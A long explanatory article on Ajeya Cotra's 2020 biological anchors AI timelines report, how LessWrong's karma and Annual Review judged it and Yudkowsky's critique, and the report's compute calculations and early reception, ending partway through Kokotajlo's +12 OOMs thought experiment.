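# The biological anchors AI timelines report and Yudkowsky's critique: how each was judged from 2020 to 2026

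## The forums, the forecast and how standing is recorded

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the American funder Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, that estimated when AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such an AI with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, and her central estimate was about 2050. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, published a long critique there. He argued that forecasts of this kind never work and that this one put the date too late.

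Members of LessWrong vote each year on which older posts made a lasting contribution. The report came first among members with long records on the site in *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022). The critique came 94th of 149 in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023). AI then improved faster than the report's central date allowed for. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a longtime LessWrong contributor, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He said most estimates now under discussion run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he judged Yudkowsky's reasoning for an earlier date "basically on the mark".

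Alexander also called the report "incredibly prescient" in many ways, and he did not think events had so far borne out Yudkowsky's objection to the whole method. Nobody had asked the voters which date was right. Whether they made a mistake depends on what they were voting on, when they voted and who they were.

### The people and the places

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006. Yudkowsky opened the new site in 2009 with a run of daily essays, now known as the Sequences, that attracted much of its early readership. He had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. The *LessWrong FAQ* (2019), written by Ruby, a member of the site's team, gives this as the main historical reason a rationality site has so many posts about AI.

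The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for AI safety researchers. Everything on it also appears automatically on LessWrong, so Cotra's draft had two audiences. The EA Forum has its own readers and scores, and serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and had funded AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In his first post on the dispute, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*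 (2022), Alexander put the funder's resources at $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field.

Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016, after studying computer science at Berkeley. She led its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and has since moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's staff profile, *Ajeya Cotra*, describes her work as assessing the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Rob Wiblin, interviewing her for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introduced her as very influential in AI circles and listed her timelines work first among the reasons.

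The post that forum members voted on, Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), is a few paragraphs long and links to a folder that held the 169-page report and a Python model. Cotra told readers that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that there might well be errors. She asked them not to share the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary conversation. It opens in 1988, with a version of Yudkowsky telling the roboticist Hans Moravec that people almost never correctly predict when a new technology will arrive until it is about two years away.

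### What a timeline is, and why the date mattered

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which some event happens. Cotra's timeline is for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the report gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

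The median, here 2052 (often rounded to 2050), is the year by which the forecaster gives even odds that transformative AI will have arrived. The report's figures put about 40% of the probability between 2031 and 2052, roughly 30% between 2052 and 2100, and the last fifth or so on later dates or never. It is easy to misread the median as a prediction that transformative AI will arrive in or near 2052.

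If transformative AI arrived in 2030, that would fall within the earliest tenth of the report's distribution, a bad result but one that Cotra had explicitly allowed for. How bad depends on how competing forecasts did. A forecaster who had given even odds by 2031 would have put five times as much probability on the early outcome and would deserve proportionally more credit. Yudkowsky is hard to score this way because he gave few numbers. The closest thing Alexander could find was Yudkowsky's even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Alexander described as not totally serious.

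Forecasts also give dates for different events. Yudkowsky wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly a system that can do the range of thinking humans can. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so the world could in principle have one some years before the other. More recent forecasts often use a narrower event. In February 2026, for example, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Forecasters and their critics, including Alexander, often switch between these events, and that alone may explain a gap of a few years between two forecasts.

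The introduction to AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview with Cotra, says that people who want to shape powerful AI, or foresee its consequences, need to know when it might appear. A funder that expects it in thirty years can pay for doctoral students and wait for new fields to develop around them, while one that expects it in eight should back people who already know the subject and work on systems like the ones that exist. Researchers choosing what to study face much the same problem. Cotra's caveats did not much reduce the forecast's importance for such decisions. Alexander noted that Open Philanthropy called the document "informal", and remarked that a 169-page text likely to affect millions of dollars in funding was, by some standards, fairly formal.

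### Karma and curation

Every post on LessWrong has a score called karma. Readers vote it up or down, and the site weights each vote by the voter's own karma, the total earned by their posts and comments. According to a help page by the LessWrong user jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down longer, counts for one point from a new account, six from a member with 1,000 karma, nine at 10,000 and sixteen at 500,000. Ten strong upvotes from members with 10,000 karma therefore add 90 points, as much as ordinary upvotes from 90 newcomers, so readers can't tell from a post's karma alone whether many people liked it or only a few high-karma members did.

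The score also doesn't show whether voters agreed with the post. Ruby asks members to vote up what they want to see more of. In 2022 the site began letting people record agreement separately, but only on comments. Posts from the Alignment Forum show a second score from the votes of that forum's members, which at least separates the specialists from everyone else.

Timing also affects a post's karma. LessWrong's front page ranks posts by a mixture of karma and newness, so popular posts stay up longer but all of them sink, and most votes come from people reading in the first few weeks. The report reached the EA Forum late. A moderator there came across the draft "well after" it had gone up on LessWrong and copied it over in December 2020, with Cotra's permission. The EA Forum post has 35 karma and no comments. Effective altruists were interested in what a major funder of their movement thought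 about AI, but those who cared had probably already read the report elsewhere.

Comparing karma across years is even less reliable. The EA Forum post *Revisiting the karma system* points out that members' votes count for more as they accumulate karma, so later posts get more points for the same enthusiasm. Its author also worried about groupthink, since a fairly small number of people can decide what everyone else sees, and had a five-point vote after writing fewer than a dozen posts. LessWrong uses the same scale. The report and the critique were published fifteen months apart, long enough for some of this drift to affect any comparison between them.

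LessWrong's moderators curate about three posts a week that they think are especially well-written, insightful or important. They mark these posts with a star and email them to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 by January 2025. Curation reflects the judgment of a few editors, usually made soon after a post is published. It also brings the post new readers, who then vote on it, so curation and high karma are not really independent measures of a post's standing.

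Links from later posts last longer than either. Well over a hundred posts and comments, some from 2026, link to Cotra's note. This is good evidence that people kept using the report, though a fair number of those posts and comments criticize it.

### The Annual Review

LessWrong's team set up the Annual Review because it did not trust first impressions, including its own. Each winter, members go back to posts from roughly the year before last. The reasoning is that after a year the excitement has worn off, but people can still remember how an idea affected them. The EA Forum quoted this reasoning when it started a similar exercise in *Effective Altruism: The First Decade*.

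The 2020 Review, in which LessWrong members judged Cotra's report, ran from December 2021 to 25 January 2022. Anyone who had registered before 2020 could vote. In the opening round, a single positive vote nominated a post (the organisers raised this to two for posts from 2021). Members then spent a month discussing the posts and writing reviews, and the organisers offered prizes for the most helpful reviews. *2020 Review: The Discussion Phase* suggested questions for reviewers, including what a post had added to the conversation and whether it was "epistemically sound". Only posts with at least one review went on to the final vote. Members nominated 400 of the site's roughly 3,000 posts from 2020 and reviewed 121. Even a post in the lower half of the final list had therefore been nominated and reviewed.

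In the final vote, a member could give each post 1 for "good", 4 for "quite important" or 9 for "extremely important", or the same numbers with a minus sign. *2020 Review: Final Voting* (2022) explains that a vote of strength *n* used (*n*² + *n*)/2 points, so a 1 used 1 point, a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45. Each voter had 500 points, enough for eleven 9s. Twenty 9s would have needed 900 points, so the system divided the points for each vote by 1.8, from 45 down to 25. Each 9 then counted as about 6.6, the strength that 25 points allowed, so members who gave too many strong votes weakened all of their votes.

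Negative votes are harder to interpret. They stand for "misleading, harmful or unimportant", which are three different complaints, and a total near zero could come from general indifference or from positive and negative votes cancelling out. One member also noticed that a vote of −1 uses only one point, so a voter could mark down nearly every post on the list and still have three-quarters of their points left for favourites.

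Only members with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review. Later Reviews let in everyone with an old enough account but reported the 1,000-karma group's votes separately, and the organisers give that group more weight when they compile collections of the best posts. For the posts of 2020, they also tallied the votes of Alignment Forum members separately. Which post came first depended on the group: the report led among high-karma members and Alignment Forum members, while a tool for estimating Covid risk led among all voters. Only 211 people voted on the posts of 2020 and 238 on those of 2021, and the members whose votes count most had already earned karma on the site for their own writing.

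*The 2020 Review* (2021) asked people to vote on how important an intellectual contribution a post had made. A forecast can be important because it gives people a shared way to argue, even if its date is wrong. A vote, such as a 9, could record only the importance, so members had to use the written reviews to say both. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called Cotra's report "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines" and said that all discussion of the subject should begin with her framework. In the same review, he argued that her estimate of the computation required was substantially too high, and that it might fall faster than she projected, which would bring the date forward.

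## How the 2020 report calculated a date for transformative AI

Before Cotra, forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky had estimated the computing power of a human brain and asked when a computer that powerful would become cheap. Their forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out most of the cost, because a computer fast enough to run a mind also needs the right program. Modern AI developers find their programs by training, which means tuning the adjustable numbers in a large model, called parameters, over a huge quantity of examples. In 2021 she told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that her report was the first thorough public attempt to estimate the cost of this training.

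In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using the methods of 2020. She expressed the estimate as a very wide probability distribution over the total number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations). She then asked when a developer could afford that much computation, given that better methods would reduce the requirement, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow. For each year from 2025 to 2100, her model compares the largest training run anyone could pay for with the distribution of requirements. The share of the distribution below the affordable amount is the probability that a transformative model is within reach by that year.

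She also defined "transformative" numerically, as making the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. A transformative model is a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran copies of it everywhere.

The project grew out of Cotra's discussions with her technical advisers, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. She warned readers not to take the result as either man's view.

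### From a brain to a training run

Every anchor depends in some way on how much computation a brain does. Cotra took this figure from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, whose central estimate was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She explained to Filan that each synapse (a connection between neurons) fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Neurons are about a thousand times rarer, so complex processes inside a neuron would change the total only if they took over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse firing. Carlsmith considered many ways the brain might be doing extra computation and found most of them implausible. The estimate could still be off by a factor of a hundred or so, and many people think it is too simple for an organ so poorly understood.

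Cotra then estimated how much computation a transformative model would need compared with a brain. She reasoned that human inventions are often worse than their natural counterparts. A camera has fewer effective megapixels than an eye and takes more energy to make, and solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do but cost far more to manufacture. She therefore guessed that the AI designs of 2020 were about a hundred times less efficient than the brain. But a transformative model wouldn't need every human ability, which might reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. She settled on a model that does ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which is three or four words for a language model.

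Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. Typical neural networks use roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input, and she thought a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second. Dividing 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by the product of these two ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

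Bigger models need more training data. To estimate how much more, Cotra relied mainly on measurements of language models that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020. Putting everything together gives the formula for her neural-network anchors:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α describe how the number of training samples grows with model size, with central values of about 1,700 and 0.8. *H*, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds each sample must last to show whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

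A worked example, with a horizon of 8.8 hours, goes like this:

1. *P* is 3 × 10¹⁴. Raised to the power 0.8, it comes to about 3.8 × 10¹¹.
2. Multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, or roughly two for every parameter.
3. Each sample lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, so the model needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ subjective seconds of experience.
4. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, training takes about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

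Cotra's median for this case is 3 × 10³⁴, about seven times lower. Her model multiplied probability distributions, and the median of such a product can differ from the product of the central values. The discrepancy is small compared with the range of the combined answer, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

In the report's formula, a larger model needs both more computation per sample and more samples. A model that does ten times as much computation per second also tends to have ten times as many parameters, so it needs about six times as many samples. Training it therefore takes roughly sixty times as much computation.

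### How long the model must wait for feedback

Horizon length was the input Cotra felt least sure of when she wrote the report. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The formula multiplies by horizon length, so a horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times more computation.

A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately, so its horizon can be as short as one word. A system that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and gets feedback only on whether it won has a horizon nearer ten minutes. Natural selection is at the long end of the range, because the feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which takes years.

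Cotra's case for long horizons began with how slowly machines learn. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years. A model that could take over large parts of the economy, or do the hardest parts of science, would face situations missing from its training data, and Cotra thought it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that researchers could design such a learning method by hand, since the standard one had not become much more efficient in decades. She expected them to use meta-learning instead, which means training a model until it develops its own, better way of learning. Evolution had produced the human way of learning by testing animals over lifetimes of months or years, so telling which of two similar models learned better might take a comparable amount of experience.

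There were several ways around this. People can reward a model for behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and string them together. Some long-range skills may be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's Dota bot had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts around twenty, but it beat strong human players because its excellent short-range fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

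A realistic training run would mix lessons of many lengths, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, the lessons range from one second to about 32 years, each kind ten times longer than the last. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest kind, 80% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If each 80% is changed to 20%, the average is 4.4 years. Cotra was at first sympathetic to the view that long lessons would account for most of the computation. By the end she was very uncertain, and she thought differing intuitions on this point explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

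She therefore divided the neural-network anchor into three:

- **Short horizon:** one second to 17 minutes, with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP.
- **Medium horizon:** 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
- **Long horizon:** about 12 days to 32 years, with a median of 10³⁸ FLOP.

When Filan asked what might change her mind, Cotra suggested training a model on a puzzle game such as *Baba Is You*, in which a good player might need an hour to solve a level and gets no score along the way. If the model learned the game with far less compute than an hour-long horizon implied, she would put a lot more weight on the short-horizon anchor. Nobody had directly studied horizon length at that point, and she thought such research would improve estimates like hers more than anything else would.

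### A lifetime, a genome and the whole of evolution

The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs 10²⁴ FLOP in the billion seconds (about 32 years) a person takes to reach peak productivity. This is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the estimate by a factor of 1,000, which she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She raised it because AI models needed hundreds or thousands of human lifetimes of experience to learn much narrower skills, and because babies may be born with some evolved knowledge, such as what a face looks like. This put the median at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a later correction for what companies could already afford raised it to 10²⁸.

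For the evolution anchor, at the other extreme, Cotra supposed that researchers would have to repeat all of natural selection's search, from the first animals with neurons to humans. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as sophisticated as a nematode worm, performing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, that is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra believed engineers could improve on evolution, for instance by using smaller populations, but she did not lower the figure. She had spent the least time on this anchor and thought she might have undercounted evolution's computation in other ways.

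Unlike these two anchors, the genome anchor depends on the size of the model. A human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, yet that is enough to specify how a brain develops and learns. Cotra kept the estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second but replaced the hundreds of trillions of parameters with 750 million, and used horizons of one to 32 years. Even with horizons this long, the requirement is only about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

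She was sceptical of this anchor because nobody built models with so few parameters for so much computation. She also thought there should already be signs of it if it were right. She estimated that training an ordinary neural network to learn new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which could explain why no one had managed it. If only a genome's worth of parameters mattered, it would have cost two or three million dollars, and several groups had already tried something similar without success. She found the anchor more useful as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary model's training would need long samples.

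### Turning six guesses into one distribution

Some of these estimates imply that a company could already have trained transformative AI in 2020. Cotra thought this unlikely, because with so much money at stake someone would probably have done it. She set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, to zero. She also reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. She told Filan that people who expected transformative AI within about five years objected to this step because it nearly ruled out their view in advance.

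She then gave each anchor a weight, the probability that it best described the minimum computation required. She started with the largest, the evolution anchor, and was about 90% confident that its amount of computation, or less, would be enough. AlphaStar had used less computation than her figures implied for one second of evolution, and it could do far more than the jellyfish-like creatures that had the first neurons. She could see someone putting the chance that this amount would not be enough at 25%, but not at 50%. She was 80% confident that the amount in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, so the evolution anchor got a weight of 10%.

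Within that 80%, Cotra gave the medium horizon the largest weight, 30%. She thought the shortcuts could plausibly bring a horizon of months down to hours or days, but was less confident that they could bring it down to seconds. She gave the short horizon 20%, the long horizon 15%, the genome 10% and the lifetime 5%. A 2022 visual summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

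The last 10% stands for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough. Cotra couldn't estimate how much computation transformative AI would take in that case, so she counted whatever probability remained there as no transformative AI this century. She lowered it from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100 to allow for breakthroughs that might make an impossible task feasible.

Cotra called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of the criticism she had received by 2021 concerned them. As a check, she gave all six anchors the same weight. The probability of transformative AI within 30 years barely changed, but the probabilities for the next five or ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most, changed a lot.

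### Better methods, cheaper chips and larger budgets

The requirement falls after 2020 as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Cotra's main evidence for the speed of this progress was Hernandez and Brown (2020), an OpenAI study. The two researchers trained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, on a standard test called ImageNet. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which means the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* gives a similar figure, 17 months, for matching a stronger model called ResNet-50.

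Cotra also used a 2013 study by Katja Grace of progress in six areas, including games and factoring numbers. Christiano, who knew the results, thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with the computation needed for training halving every two to three years for most anchors and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. Image recognition has a clear benchmark that many researchers compete to improve on, whereas nobody could directly measure the computation needed to train a transformative model, let alone work on reducing it. Progress would have to come as a by-product of other work, and might have to happen in several areas at once, such as vision and language. These are sensible reasons to assume a halving time longer than 16 months, but they don't determine how much longer, and Cotra expected many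 readers to choose different numbers. She also limited the total improvement. She told Filan she had "basically nothing to go on" when guessing these limits, though she did give the anchors that needed the least computation less room to improve.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | about 100-fold |
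| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | about 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | about 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | about 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

Cotra had spent very little time on the forecast of algorithmic progress, according to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison of her inputs with those from a forecasting tournament. She told Filan that it was probably the worst of her three estimates about the future, the others being hardware prices and spending. But Hadshar also notes that Cotra described the hardware figures as the least robust in the report, especially after 2040. It was clear in 2020, at any rate,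 that none of the three was on firm ground. (Algorithmic progress later turned out to be the input that mattered most to the argument over the report's date.)

For hardware, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, more slowly than in earlier decades but faster than in recent years. She didn't want to extend the slow recent trend for several times longer than the fast one had lasted, and she expected some help from specialised chips and perhaps from new technologies such as optical computing. Computation had become a trillion times cheaper over the previous 75 years. She guessed that prices would fall by half as many orders of magnitude in the coming decades, or about a million-fold, and then level off.

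The report projected that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years. Cotra arrived at this rate by estimating how much companies would pay for a whole project if they thought it had a good chance of building something extraordinary, and how much of that would go on the final training run. She considered past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project and capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Epoch AI gives the doubling time as two years, but the spreadsheet Cotra had open during the interview used two and a half, so spending didn't reach the cap until 2050. Some readers told her that a trillion-dollar training run was absurd, while others said that transformative AI would be worth much more than that.

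### When the lines cross

The calculation here uses the report's central values. On an optimistic estimate, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. A $1 billion training run could then use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than even the lifetime anchor's median.

By 2050 prices would have halved ten more times, and a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A budget of $800 billion, near the cap, would buy roughly 3 × 10³² FLOP. Better methods would have reduced the median medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP almost to its floor of 3 × 10³¹. The budget would therefore cover more than half of the medium-horizon distribution, and that anchor would contribute more than 15 of its 30 percentage points to the total for 2050.

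For each year, the model adds up such contributions from all six anchors. The anchors that require the least computation supply most of the probability in early years. The evolution anchor adds little until late in the century, because even after a 100,000-fold improvement its median requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, roughly the most anyone could afford in 2100 under these assumptions.

With Cotra's preferred inputs, the model gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary. Hadshar puts the 2050 figure at 46%. The 2031 and 2052 dates that Astral Codex Ten quoted come from the same curve. Cotra rounded the median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

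In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The organisation wanted to check this estimate, so it was particularly interested in the probability of transformative AI by 2036. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a later critique, quotes the report's best guess as 18%. In the AXRP interview, Cotra read out 20% from her spreadsheet.

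She also published a conservative and an aggressive set of inputs. The conservative set gave a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of 2090, while the aggressive set gave a 45% chance by 2036. Readers could therefore accept the whole framework and still disagree widely about when transformative AI was likely to arrive.

Changing one input at a time usually had less effect. Starting the largest budget at $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling spending every year raised the probability for 2036 from 20% to 25%. Spending could grow by only two or three orders of magnitude before reaching the cap, so it could not affect the forecast as much as the training requirement, which differs between anchors by a factor of up to 10¹³.

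### What the report does not assume

Cotra forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative model, and used that date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She based the forecast on training one enormous model because this resembled how the best systems of 2020 were made and because she could estimate its cost, but she did not assume that developers would build transformative AI this way. They might build it sooner with a collection of specialised models, or with some method nobody had thought of. Epoch AI suggests reading the result as a "soft upper bound" on the date, since training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach.

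The bound is soft because transformative AI could also take longer. Money for computation doesn't guarantee that developers will have suitable data, or simulated environments in which a model can practise for the equivalent of years. The calculation also doesn't allow for regulation. Filan added that a huge training run might take decades, even on hardware that a company could afford. Cotra thought developers could avoid most of this delay by processing many samples at once, though she was less sure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons. Overall, she thought her model gave too much probability to the near future, because unexpected obstacles would cause delays, and too little to the more distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

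The anchors are also looser than their names suggest. If researchers trained a transformative model with about 10²⁸ FLOP, Cotra would count this as a success for the lifetime anchor, even if the model did not learn the way a child does. She used the anchors mainly to spread probability sensibly over a range of amounts of training compute. Before the report, she felt, people tended to fall into two camps. One expected human-level AI any day because computers were already as powerful as brains, and the other expected it in seventy years because current methods would never be enough. The anchors gave her reasons to put probability on what she saw as the wide range between these views.

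Cotra saw a weakness in using biology to estimate the compute requirement. Someone in 1950 or 1960 could have made much the same argument and might have centred their estimate on the same value, even though the methods of the time were far worse. Their forecast would then have subtracted decades of progress from the wrong starting requirement. She tried to tie her estimate to 2020 by comparing current technologies, such as cameras, with their natural counterparts. She also made the distribution for the AI model's size so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would hardly change the result.

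## First responses to the report, September 2020 to November 2021

*Draft report on AI timelines* appeared on LessWrong on 18 September 2020. Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she had worked on it from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it after an internal review. She asked readers not to spread the graphs, which one reader found odd because anyone could open the post. Others thought she meant one-line summaries and charts without context, and that a hard-to-navigate folder of Google documents would slow their spread anyway.

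In January 2021, while taking questions on the EA Forum, Cotra explained why she hadn't publicized the report more widely. Some people in the field whom she had consulted worried that wider publicity might encourage companies to build powerful AI faster. She deferred to them, though she wasn't convinced that it would do more harm than good. She guessed that very few people outside effective altruism and AI safety had heard of the report.

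### How a draft became the standard reference

The report spread quickly inside those circles. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, devoted a whole issue of his Alignment Newsletter to it on 14 October 2020. He left out the graphs, as Cotra had asked, but explained the calculation from beginning to end, so readers could argue about it without reading the 169 pages. At least eleven more issues of the newsletter linked to the report over the following year.

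Shah also adopted the forecast with only slight edits, which he wrote was rare for him with a quantitative model. His version had a median of about 2055. He made the date earlier by dropping the genome anchor and moving weight from long horizons to short and medium ones. He reasoned that even if a scientist needed a year to produce one useful piece of feedback, that was only 2,000 working hours, near the bottom of the long-horizon range. Other changes made the date later. A $1 billion training run by 2025 seemed to him too much too soon, because it implied a project costing perhaps $10 billion, about 40% of Google's yearly research budget. He also expected delays from public opposition and from the work of making such systems reliable.

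Cotra had made it easy for readers to change her model's inputs. The research organisation Ought had connected the model to its forecasting tool, Elicit, where readers could enter their own numbers and compare the results with those of Cotra, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. People who disagreed with Cotra often did so by changing her inputs, which still helped to establish her framework.

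In 2021 Cotra discussed the report with 80,000 Hours and AXRP. She told Filan, AXRP's host, that if she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have cared more about slow, broad projects, such as working with high-school students, and less about the machine-learning researchers of the time.

Holden Karnofsky then brought the forecast to a more general audience in his "Most Important Century" series, which argued that AI could make this century the most important in human history. His summary of the report, published in August 2021, focused on AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He was not an independent judge, because he helped lead Open Philanthropy and Cotra had set out partly to check his 2016 estimate. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky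 (2021) accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had described to him, but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. By early 2022, Astral Codex Ten referred to a "small cottage industry" of summaries.

### The comments under the draft

Kokotajlo thought Cotra had treated the evidence unevenly. She had reduced the probability of small computing requirements because no company had yet built anything transformative. He argued that she should also reduce the probability of very large requirements, because recent progress was far more impressive than one would expect if AI still needed fifteen orders of magnitude more computing. Cotra answered that she had already done so by giving the long-horizon and evolution anchors low weights.

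He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was the most impressive model he knew of and had only about a thousandth as many parameters as a brain has synapses. Cotra replied that anyone who thought a much larger GPT would be transformative could put more weight on the short-horizon anchor. She didn't think the evidence from GPT-3 justified a high probability, because she expected transformative work to need longer horizons.

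Another commenter questioned the assumption that companies would already have profited from AI if it were close. Self-driving car developers had spent far more than AlphaStar's training budget and still had no finished product. Someone answered that the cars' neural networks were probably at least a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, so the developers' failure was weak evidence of what large models could do. On the EA Forum, a reader added that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. If GPT-3 had existed for fifty years, it would be used throughout writing jobs, but its successors were likely to arrive long before that happened.

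In her answer, Cotra said she expected growth to accelerate gradually, with the world economy growing by about 10% a year at some point before it grew by 30%. This assumption was unrelated to biology, but it was one reason she gave only about a 10% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable within ten years, since such an early date would leave no time for gradual acceleration. A reader who expected AI to improve faster than the economy could absorb it therefore had grounds for an earlier date without changing any of the biological anchors.

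Some suggestions concerned things the model left out. One commenter asked whether Cotra had allowed for AI systems that help train better AI systems, a feedback loop with no equivalent in evolution. The same commenter proposed repeating the exercise as if in 1998, 2012 or 2015, to see whether it gave consistent answers. This would have directly tested the weakness Cotra had noticed in using biology to estimate the computing requirement.

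Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objected that the genome anchor treated the genome as a small set of trained parameters. He argued that the genome corresponds to the design of a learning method, and the synapses to the parameters that the method adjusts.

### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo thought the most important disagreement was over how much computation would be enough. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), part of an investigation for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Kokotajlo (2021) asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind would then have used 10³⁵ FLOP to train AlphaStar instead of 10²³. He asked what people would have built by the end of 2020 with such computers but no better ideas than they really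 had.

He described five projects. In the first, OmegaStar, developers make AlphaStar ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. They train it on all 30,000 games in the online store Steam, giving it as much practice at each as AlphaStar had at StarCraft. This takes about 10³⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the budget. They use the rest to train it to predict text, images and video, and to let billions of people talk to it.

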